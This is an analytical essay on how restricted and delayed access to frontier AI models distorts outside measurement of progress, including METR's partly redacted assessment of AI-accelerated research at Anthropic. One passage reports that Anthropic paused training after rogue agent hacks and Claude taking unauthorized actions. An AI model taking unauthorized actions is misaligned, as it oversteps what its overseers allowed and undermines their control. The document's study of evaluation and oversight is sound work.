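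Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that it is now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The company will also try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants a law that would require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

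Some readers doubted that the delay set Anthropic back much. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. Outsiders can't tell how much the delay slowed Anthropic without seeing its original schedule. The transfer of more than 100 people is better evidence than the delay that the company is giving something up, because those people can't build models while they're reassigned.

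Other pauses came earlier in the year. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July, but it disclosed the pause only around the beginning of September, in an announcement described in Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its old work. Someone watching only Anthropic's releases in August would not have known about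 the pause or the reassignments.

### The White House vetting plan

Government review can add to the wait. Concern about Mythos led President Trump to sign an executive order on 2 June that set up a voluntary review system. A company can let the government examine one of its strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing it.

Officials worked out the details over the summer, mostly in private. On 4 August the White House met technology companies, and the plan at that point would have exempted lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the administration finalised the framework that month. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still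 not published it. By then, a coalition from the left and the right had called for its publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones, while open-source developers had largely been left out.

The framework is voluntary, but the Commerce Department's June order left Anthropic no choice. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A model's release date can therefore depend on officials as well as its developer, under rules the public has not seen.

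A 30-day review may delay a release by less than 30 days, because the company can do its own final testing at the same time. Even a full month's delay would affect outsiders' view of research progress more than the progress itself, because the developer can use the model throughout.

### How far free, older and open models trail

Few good figures exist on how many people use free or older models. Adoption surveys seldom separate these users from people who pay for the newest models, and sales data such as OpenRouter's cover only paying customers, who switch models quickly.

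Being a version behind can make a large difference to what a person sees AI do. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 acceptably completes 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance work, while Fable 5.1, the version before it, completes 17.9%. The best agent in October 2025 managed 2.5%. A freelancer who tried Fable 5.1 and gave up on it would have a badly outdated idea of what AI can do in their trade, even though the model was only one version old. The gap is smaller on a test of operating a computer, where Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% and Fable 5.1 scores 83.5%.

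The best available figure for how far open-weight models trail the frontier is indirect. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models, which include many of the strongest open ones, at rarely more than six to 12 months. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, that would be a gap of 7 to 14 points. Amodei gave the estimate while arguing that a six-week delay, which would be between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, was a real sacrifice. The estimate deserves some caution because a shorter lead makes the sacrifice look bigger.

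The comparison also depends on whether one counts from the date a model is finished or the date it is released. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model of the same strength comes out in December. The open model arrives eight months after the American model's release but 11 months after the company finished it. The longer American companies hold their models back, the more a comparison of release dates understates their lead.

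### What academic tests measure

Academic researchers can publish freely and usually explain their methods, so doctors, lawyers and officials tend to trust their results. But papers take a long time to appear. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far the tested models were behind the best available.

Two researchers searched an index of academic literature for papers about language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026, and found 112,303 records. Of these, 18,574 tested at least one named model on practical work in fields such as medicine, law, programming, education or scientific reasoning, and gave a numerical result. The researchers used a language model to extract the details from titles and abstracts, and checked its output against a sample they had coded themselves. They estimate that the search found about 60% of the relevant papers.

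For each paper they calculated

gap = ECI of the best public model on the test date − ECI of the strongest model in the paper

The gap is measured from the public frontier, so it leaves out any lead that unreleased models had. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. That is about nine months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, or 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. About 17% of the papers had tested the best model available. Of the five fields, scientific reasoning had the smallest median gap, at 3.1 points, and education had the largest, at 12.6.

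The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed delay between testing and publication. Only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave a test date. For the others, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. With no delay, the median gap would be 14.8 points, because researchers would have been ignoring newer models that were already on sale. With a year's delay, it would be 3.8 points. Among the 746 papers with a usable date, the median was 3.5 points, a third of the headline figure. Those papers aren't a fair sample, because they may come from unusually careful researchers, and medical papers give a date far more often than programming ones. The typical paper clearly tests a model behind the frontier, but that model could be three months behind or a year.

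Unclear model names add a smaller error. Many papers identify the model only as "ChatGPT", which the main analysis treats as a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. If the version is instead guessed from the test date, the median gap falls to 9.0.

The gap is growing by about 4.1 points a year (95% interval 3.8 to 4.5), and it grew in every field. The faster pace of progress since reasoning models arrived would widen the gap even if researchers took no longer to adopt new models. If they always test models nine months behind the frontier, the gap is 4.5 points when the frontier rises by 6 points a year, and 10.5 points when it rises by 14.

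Researchers seem to use older models partly out of habit. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the most common main model in papers published in the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. A paper from February 2026 that tested GPT-4o in August 2025, for example, used a model that scores about 127 on the ECI, 23 points below GPT-5, which came out that August and scores 150. By the time the paper appeared, the best public model scored 156, 29 points above GPT-4o.

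This matters mainly because papers often draw conclusions that go beyond the models they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts (interval 47% to 58%) draw conclusions about AI or language models in general. The odds of such a claim rise by 23% with each year of publication, enough to raise the share from 50% to 55% in one year. Researchers can thus present a small, cheap model's failure at medical diagnosis as a failure of language models in general, which journalists can then report in headlines as a failure of AI.

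The researchers expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, but they found no such difference. They also didn't repeat any of the tests with newer models, and they warn that a result from an older model isn't necessarily wrong, since a stronger model might fail at the same diagnosis.

Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Of the papers that tested a model capable of reasoning, only 2.2% reported in the abstract whether reasoning was switched on, and 21.2% did so in the full text. Where tool use applied, only 5.6% of full texts reported it. Only 36 of the 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to the model they tested, so readers of the others could not tell whether a poor result came from the model or from how the researchers used it.

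## How limited access changes the measured pace

Outsiders who always see a new model six months late still measure the right pace, because their chart has the same slope as the developer's and is just six months out of date. They mismeasure the pace when the delay changes.

### A model of the access lag

Suppose the internal frontier stands at C(t) ECI points at time t, and the public gets each level of capability after a lag of L(t). The public frontier is then

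P(t) = C(t − L(t))

If C rises by a steady g points a year, P rises at a rate of

P′(t) = g(1 − L′(t))

where L′(t) is how fast the lag grows, in months per month. With a constant lag, L′ is zero, so the public trend has the right slope and only its level is too low, by g × L. At 14 points a year, a six-month lag hides 7 points. A growing lag lowers the slope and looks like a slowdown. A shrinking one raises it and looks like a burst of progress.

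In the invented case below, research advances by 14 points a year throughout. The lag grows from two months to eight over a year, and then a big release cuts it back to two.

| Month | Internal frontier | Lag in months | Public frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150.0 | 2 | 147.7 |
| 6 | 157.0 | 5 | 151.2 |
| 12, before the release | 164.0 | 8 | 154.7 |
| 12, after the release | 164.0 | 2 | 161.7 |

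The public frontier gains 7 points in the year, half the true rate, and then another 7 in a day. Someone following public models would probably mistake this for a slowdown followed by a breakthrough.

In practice, companies release models at intervals. Between releases, the lag grows by a month every month, so L′ is 1 and the public frontier stays flat however fast research advances. A few flat months are therefore little evidence of a slowdown. Comparing the lag just after one release with the lag just after the next is more useful. The public frontier can also fall if a company withdraws a model. When Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline in June, the best score among models on sale fell from 162.5 to 161.7, the score of GPT-5.5 Pro.

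The distortion is smaller over longer periods. If the lag grows by six months, the measured pace falls by half over one year but by only a tenth over five. To keep the public trend at half speed for three years, developers would have to let the lag grow by 18 months, which is hard when rivals are a few months behind. Limited access is therefore a plausible explanation for an unusual pace over six months, but an unlikely one over five years.

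The public trend alone isn't enough to work out both the pace of research (g) and how fast the release lag is growing (L′). A gain of 7 points a year could equally well come from steady research with a growing lag or from research that has slowed by half. To tell which, outsiders need to know when a developer first had each model, and companies seldom give that date. Claude Mythos Preview is an exception. Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026, according to hugobowne's online notes on the model's system card (the technical report a developer publishes with a model). The public got most of the same abilities with Fable 5 on 9 June, a lag of about 15 weeks.

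### What the public missed in April

Anthropic's figures can be used to test the model, because the company scored a restricted model, Mythos Preview, and a public one, Claude Opus 4.7, on the same scale. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released Opus 4.7 on 16 April. In its documentation for Opus 4.7, Anthropic drew a straight line through the scores of its earlier record-setting models, up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 AECI points a year.

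Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above that line, which is less than a month of progress and within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress. Based on public models alone, the old trend therefore seemed to continue, even though the company's best model was clearly above it.

The public got the missing points in June. On a reduced set of 11 tests, Anthropic had scored Opus 4.8, its next public model, at 155.5. Anthropic then put Mythos 5, the model underneath Fable 5, at 161.3, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview. So the company's public frontier rose by nearly 6 points in one step, while its internal frontier rose by only about 2.4. The rest was the lag shrinking. (The two sets of tests differ, but they agree on Mythos Preview to within a point.)

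The gap in points doesn't convert neatly into months here, because when capability jumps, even a short delay hides a large gap. If the early version of Mythos Preview was already stronger than Opus 4.7, Anthropic had Opus 4.7's level of capability about seven weeks before the public did. Yet the gap between the two models in April was about 4.5 points, or four months of progress at the old rate.

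I think the restriction distorted the picture of AI as a whole much less than it distorted the picture of Anthropic.

 

Todd noted in the spring that Epoch AI had not published a score for Mythos Preview, but outsiders had converted Anthropic's figure to the public scale and got about 161. That score was roughly on the industry's trend, although on Anthropic's own scale the model looked like six months of progress in two months. A reader pointed out that both results use the same Anthropic data. They differ because one compares Anthropic with its own past and the other compares it with a frontier that OpenAI had been setting.

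Later scores support the conversion. Fable 5 scores 162.5 on the public index, which would put Mythos Preview at about 160. Epoch AI's September trend line, extended back to 7 April, gives 159.6. Anthropic had been behind the industry's trend, and its limited-access model brought it level.

### One jump or a faster trend

Mythos Preview's score could mean that Anthropic's progress had sped up, but the size of the speed-up depends on where the trend line is split. Anthropic fitted one line before the break point and one after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried three break points and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The slopes in the table come from *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), and the ratio for Sonnet 4.5 comes from hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

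| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | | about 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The last ratio is so high because the later line covers only two months and depends almost entirely on one model. A two-point error in Mythos Preview's score would change a slope over two months by about 12 points a year. The same error would change a slope over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5 by about 5 points a year. Anthropic's 95% interval for the score, as of June, is 156.2 to 162.8, so an error of that size is quite possible.

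A common reply is that no lasting speed-up happened. On this view, Mythos Preview was just a larger model, and a company can make such a jump in size only occasionally. Todd points out that it cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that it belonged to a new tier above Opus. Anthropic attributed the improvement to human research and kept the details secret.

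If the reply is right, comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.7 mixes the effect of delayed release with the effect of model size. The same research could produce a large model above the old trend line and a smaller one on it, and the public would be getting smaller models, and getting them later.

The two views predict different scores for the next large model, Mythos 5, which came out nine weeks after Mythos Preview. If scores had jumped once and then continued at the old slope, Mythos 5 should have scored about 161.3. A slope of 28.8 would have given about 164, and a slope of 67.4 about 170.5. It scored 161.3, with an interval from 157.3 to 165.4, which is strong evidence against the fourfold speed-up but doesn't rule out a twofold one. Anthropic read the result as the old trend shifted up by one jump.

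In July Anthropic gave its next model, Claude Opus 5, a score of 162.1, which made it the first Opus model above the old trend and about as capable as Mythos 5. Its size alone doesn't explain the score. Anthropic may have used its larger models to train this smaller one, in which case Opus 5 was catching up with the earlier jump. The company saw no further change in the slope but called the evidence inconclusive.

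A combination of the two views may fit best. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replotted the longer series that METR published in November, after METR had concluded that a jump alone was not enough. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. But the slope was 34.8 points a year for Opus models alone and 27 to 29 for Mythos models. Those trends can't both last, because the Opus line would soon cross the Mythos line. The measured pace therefore depends on which models someone includes as well as where they put the break.

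By November, nostalgebraist could see Anthropic's speed-up in the ordinary ECI without including any internal models. Restricting Mythos Preview had delayed this public evidence by some months.

### Scores missing from the index

A public index can't rank a model that its publisher can't test. On 17 April, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026) reported the closest race in its index's history. Opus 4.7 scored 57, four points more than Opus 4.6, and tied for first place with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. From this ranking, which left out Mythos Preview, a reader could easily have concluded that the three companies had converged, or even that all three were approaching the same limit.

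The tie held only among models on sale. The day before, Anthropic's own chart had shown Opus 4.7 ahead of its public rivals on a number of key benchmarks but behind Mythos Preview, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports.

Companies tend to hold back their strongest models, so the scores missing from an index are mostly high ones and the measured frontier is too low. Scores missing at random would only make the index less precise. Scores that arrive late can also change how earlier progress looks. If an index adds a restricted model months after its announcement and dates it to the announcement, a plateau that people argued about at the time disappears from the chart. If the index uses the date of general release, the plateau stays and a jump follows it.

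### Testing a model below its best

Outsiders who do get access often have little time. METR had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1. If one attempt at a task takes half a day, evaluators can make at most 20 attempts in succession in that time, and fewer if they have to fix the setup in between. If a stronger model works on a longer task for three days, they can make only three attempts. A fixed window therefore limits the testing of newer models more than older ones, which can make progress look slower.

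In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes an outside partner's test of whether the model could rediscover five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project. The model found four, while Opus 4.6 had found two. Anthropic says the test was severely short of time and treats the result as a lower bound. But the model also tested its hypotheses too little, among other faults, so it might have missed the fifth insight even with more time.

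Safeguards can reverse a trend. In CyberGym, a model has to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software from a description of each. Anthropic ran the test with and without its safeguards.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | 73.1% | 78.8% |
| Safeguards on | 7.1% | 1.0% |

The newer model was better at the task, but someone testing it with safeguards on would have seen the score fall by six sevenths. The effect is this large only in fields that the safeguards target. Still, a tester who doesn't know which requests a company blocks may mistake a refusal for a failure.

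Small budgets have a milder effect. The UK AI Security Institute allows up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at its simulated network attacks. That would cost $2,500 at Mythos Preview's April list price for input, and a careful tester wants at least ten attempts. Short time limits can also lower scores. ExploitBench scores how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into an attack. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on this benchmark, it raised the limit for each attempt from 5 hours to 12 so that models set to think longer wouldn't run out of time. An outsider who kept the original limit could have got a lower score from the same model.

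### How secrecy can inflate a model

All the distortions described so far hide progress or delay when outsiders see it. But outsiders also have to trust much of what they hear about a restricted model, and the developer chooses what they hear. The choice of benchmarks was Anthropic's greatest source of uncertainty about Mythos Preview's AECI score, and it acknowledged that a different reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. Outsiders couldn't try a different selection without the internal tests.

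A developer has conflicting interests when it reports on its own progress. An impressive secret model attracts customers and investors, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at AI doubling the company's pace of progress, so the company also has a reason to find that AI didn't cause a speed-up. When Anthropic did reach that finding, its most direct evidence was interviews with the researchers involved, and it admitted that this was also the evidence it could least support in public.

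Even people with full access can overestimate a new model. In the first weeks of internal use, some people at Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. When the company looked into each claim, it found that the contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. If those early claims had leaked, outsiders could not have corrected them.

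One claim that became public was that Mythos Preview made Anthropic's technical staff about four times as productive. The figure is the geometric mean of 130 answers to an informal, voluntary poll on the company's chat system. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the figure and calls the evidence on how much the model sped up AI research extremely limited. Todd reports an estimate of 1.6 times from Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt.

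People also disagreed about what a fourfold gain in productivity would mean for overall progress. Anthropic thought staff would need to be roughly 40 times as productive before progress doubled, since research also needs computing power. A note published by METR (2026) in July gives a guess of about 3.5 times. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain speeds it up by about 30% on Anthropic's assumption and more than doubles it on the note's. The note also lists reasons the amount of code staff produce can overstate their productivity. For example, AI-written code may be more than twice as long as it needs to be, and some of it does jobs nobody would have bothered with before.

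Guesses about an unseen model can also go beyond the evidence. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the AECI jump into a time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview. It then calculated that if the horizon doubled every month, it would exceed five working years by the end of 2026, though it called this scenario unlikely and the numbers extremely uncertain. The top of METR's interval for the model was only 55 hours, and by November the horizon was reportedly still taking more than three months to double.

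In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares the model with the earlier model GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld because it didn't know what effects a text generator would have. GPT-2 proved harmless, though Mowshowitz thinks the caution was reasonable at the time. When a company withholds a model, it shows that the company is worried, which is only indirect evidence of what the model can do.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview's hacking skills

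Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, matched it on a range of security benchmarks, and that no wave of attacks had followed GPT-5.5's release. Few of the people arguing could run Mythos Preview themselves, because access to it was restricted.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them about exploiting flaws, into an index like the ECI. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

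The sceptics had read the early results correctly, but some of those results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which testers had received first and which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several of the early benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so they couldn't have shown the difference, though newer tests such as ExploitBench could. The April version completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a network called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done even once.

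The claim about finding flaws held up less well. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners credits for this kind of search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The security start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools had.

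Epoch AI concluded that the model was a large advance in exploiting flaws, and that its advantage in finding them was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

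## What an assessment with inside access found

From August to October 2026, a small team from METR studied Anthropic's internal records to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, gives the team's conclusions but only part of its evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative.

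### What METR could see

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

The team didn't run the unreleased models itself, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR had not asked to. Anthropic instead supplied the models' scores and the date each model became available to most employees, a date outsiders rarely get.

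METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. It disclosed that one team member had talked to Anthropic about a job, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

A harder problem is that METR needs companies' permission to do this kind of work. It acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models stronger and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion. The assessment therefore can't show whether Anthropic was slowing its own progress by moving computing power to safety research.

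### How much faster the models improved

Scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. dprkay estimates the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

The 95% interval around the 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty in the scale itself. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

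This assumption about task difficulty can determine whether progress appears steady or slowing. Suppose a company's score on a test rises from 50% to 67% in one year and from 90% to 95% in a later one. If most tasks are moderately difficult and a few are very hard, as the ECI's S-curve implies, the two gains are about equal and the pace is steady. If the tasks are spread evenly from easy to hard, the later gain is less than a third as large, and progress has slowed sharply. The assumption matters more as scores approach 100%, and METR says that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

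The estimated speed-up also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slow for Anthropic. If the company's normal pace was 18 points a year instead of 15, 29 points is a speed-up of 1.6 times.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

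The unreleased models are further evidence of a lasting change, not just a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview. But they may add less evidence than the same number of independent models would, because two of them share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. dprkay considers each pair to be two versions of the same underlying model. If so, an unusually good pretraining run would raise both scores in the pair, and counting them separately would make the trend look more certain than it is.

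METR's overall judgement draws on the scores and on evidence that readers can't see. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as in the baseline period, at least on well-specified tasks. The estimate was rough, and they said that 1.3 times or three times wouldn't have surprised them.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is more confident that it accounts for more than half. Taken literally, the 80% figure means that if Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

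Because the pace is uncertain, so is AI's contribution to it. The table shows how much AI would be adding to the pace, as a multiple of the old pace, if its share were 50% or 80%.

| Pace compared with the baseline | AI's contribution at a 50% share | AI's contribution at an 80% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 2 times | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 1.6 |

All six cases are compatible with what METR says, and the largest contribution is more than ten times the smallest. AI helps modestly in the top row, but in the bottom right corner it alone adds more than the company's whole former rate of progress.

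METR reached its guess partly by ruling out faster growth in training compute, which it is confident doesn't explain the acceleration. Other causes remain possible, such as hiring, which one researcher called probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI they now try far more of them. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it.

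In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR gave these answers little weight. Even if they were right, the effect on overall progress would depend on how much other things, such as waiting for training runs, hold up research. Under Anthropic's earlier assumption that staff must be 40 times as productive for progress to double, a 12-fold gain would make progress about 1.6 times as fast. Under the 3.5-fold assumption in a July note from METR, it would make progress about four times as fast. The 1.6-fold figure is much closer to what METR found at Anthropic, so either staff overestimate how much AI helps them or research has serious bottlenecks that faster staff can't remove.

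That July note, by METR's Thomas Kwa, starts from a firmer figure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa argues that coding agents alone had therefore more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

The 80% refers to October 2026. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life". For now, the acceleration METR describes comes mostly from people doing research with AI's help.

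Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that progress roughly doubled while training compute grew no faster than before. If METR is right about the cause, this counts against the view that extra research labour barely helps without extra computing power. Computing could still limit the speed-up at several times today's pace, which Anthropic has not reached. Davidson also points out that the acceleration needs another explanation if AI did not cause it. Unless growth in other inputs, such as hiring or computing for experiments, also sped up, a given amount of research must now produce more progress than it used to.

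### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

These estimates have some practical importance because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as two conditions. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other resources.

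In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

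"Less than two" was accurate, but it gave the public a different impression from "about two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the published version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

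The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the benchmark data can't show whether the company is above or below two. The policy's wording makes the test stricter, because it compares progress with the fastest sustained rate in the past, which can't be lower than the average rate METR used as its baseline.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's findings depended on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and METR had negotiated the right to tell readers so. Its table of redacted evidence lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more capability the company gets from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also removed details of the factors other than AI that may have started the acceleration in late 2025. Some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover.

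Readers can therefore check some of METR's conclusions much better than others. Outsiders can use the published AECI scores to redraw the trend and argue about it, as dprkay did. For the 80% guess, readers have only METR's word and a few remarks from interviews. The same is true of METR's finding that nothing obvious will stop the acceleration in the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists that finding among the central conclusions, but METR says it isn't confident of it, and Anthropic removed the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

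Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from helping competitors. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

That concern is reasonable, because anyone who could see exactly which changes made Anthropic's research faster could copy them. That is also why it is so hard to establish in public what caused the acceleration: Anthropic has the most reason to remove the evidence that best explains it. Readers would probably have lost less if the company had removed the same amount of text at random.

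People with access to the redacted material can still disagree about what it shows. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Publication would let more people test those interpretations, but it might not settle which is right.

METR's record gives some reason to trust its judgement. When it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the evidence for this inadequate. It also found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Readers can also compare METR's judgement with its tests of public models, such as those Kinniment and colleagues published two weeks later. Such tests show how capable the models have become, but not why they are improving.

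### Did OpenAI's speed-up just reach Anthropic later?

In a company-by-company reading of the ECI, nostalgebraist offers an explanation of Anthropic's acceleration that doesn't require any contribution from AI. On this reading, OpenAI and Anthropic got the same one-off gain from large-scale RL, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Both companies' trends look roughly straight before and after the change.

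The main argument for this is that the industry as a whole hasn't sped up twice. If coding agents had doubled the frontier's pace after RL had already doubled it, the frontier would now be rising about four times as fast as it did originally, and it isn't. In the invented example below, company A speeds up from 7 to 14 points a year after year 1, and company B from 8 to 16 after year 2.

| Year | Company A | Company B | Frontier | Gain in the frontier |
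|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 92 | 93 | |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 |
| 2 | 114 | 108 | 114 | 14 |
| 3 | 128 | 124 | 128 | 14 |
| 4 | 142 | 140 | 142 | 14 |
| 5 | 156 | 156 | 156 | 14 |
| 6 | 170 | 172 | 172 | 16 |

An evaluator inside company B would correctly report that its rate of progress had doubled. Someone who followed only the frontier would see no change for three years after B's speed-up, and then a small one when B took the lead. nostalgebraist describes the real history as similar. In that account, Anthropic was already improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, so after both did, Anthropic caught up and took the lead.

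This could also help explain why METR's ratio fell to 1.4 when it included other developers. OpenAI's speed-up came early in METR's baseline period, so a baseline that includes its models is already fast, and any acceleration after October 2025 is smaller by comparison.

Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before METR's baseline ends. This timing is a problem for nostalgebraist's explanation, which works only if Anthropic did not do RL on a large enough scale until later. That is possible, but outsiders don't know how much RL Anthropic was doing at any point.

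METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule the explanation out, because a company can move computing power from pretraining to RL without its total growing any faster. To test the explanation, outsiders would need Anthropic's training compute and progress broken down by stage. METR's published text doesn't break down the acceleration, or AI's share of it, by stage.

METR and nostalgebraist largely agree about late 2025, since METR also thinks that something other than AI probably played a large part then. They disagree about what has kept progress fast since. METR's account depends partly on coincidence. If the pace stayed at about twice the old rate while AI's share of the increase grew to 80%, the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's help grew. This could have happened, since a one-off gain would fade eventually, but nostalgebraist's account is simpler because it has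 one cause throughout. The scores are too noisy to show whether Anthropic's pace was constant over the year.

Other companies' results would help decide between the two accounts. OpenAI already had its gain from RL in 2024, so a second sharp acceleration there would be hard to explain without AI's help. So far there is only a hint of one, with OpenAI's best score rising by roughly 18 points a year during 2026, compared with a long-run frontier trend of 14. If a company with weak coding agents adopted large-scale RL and its pace doubled, that would show RL was enough.

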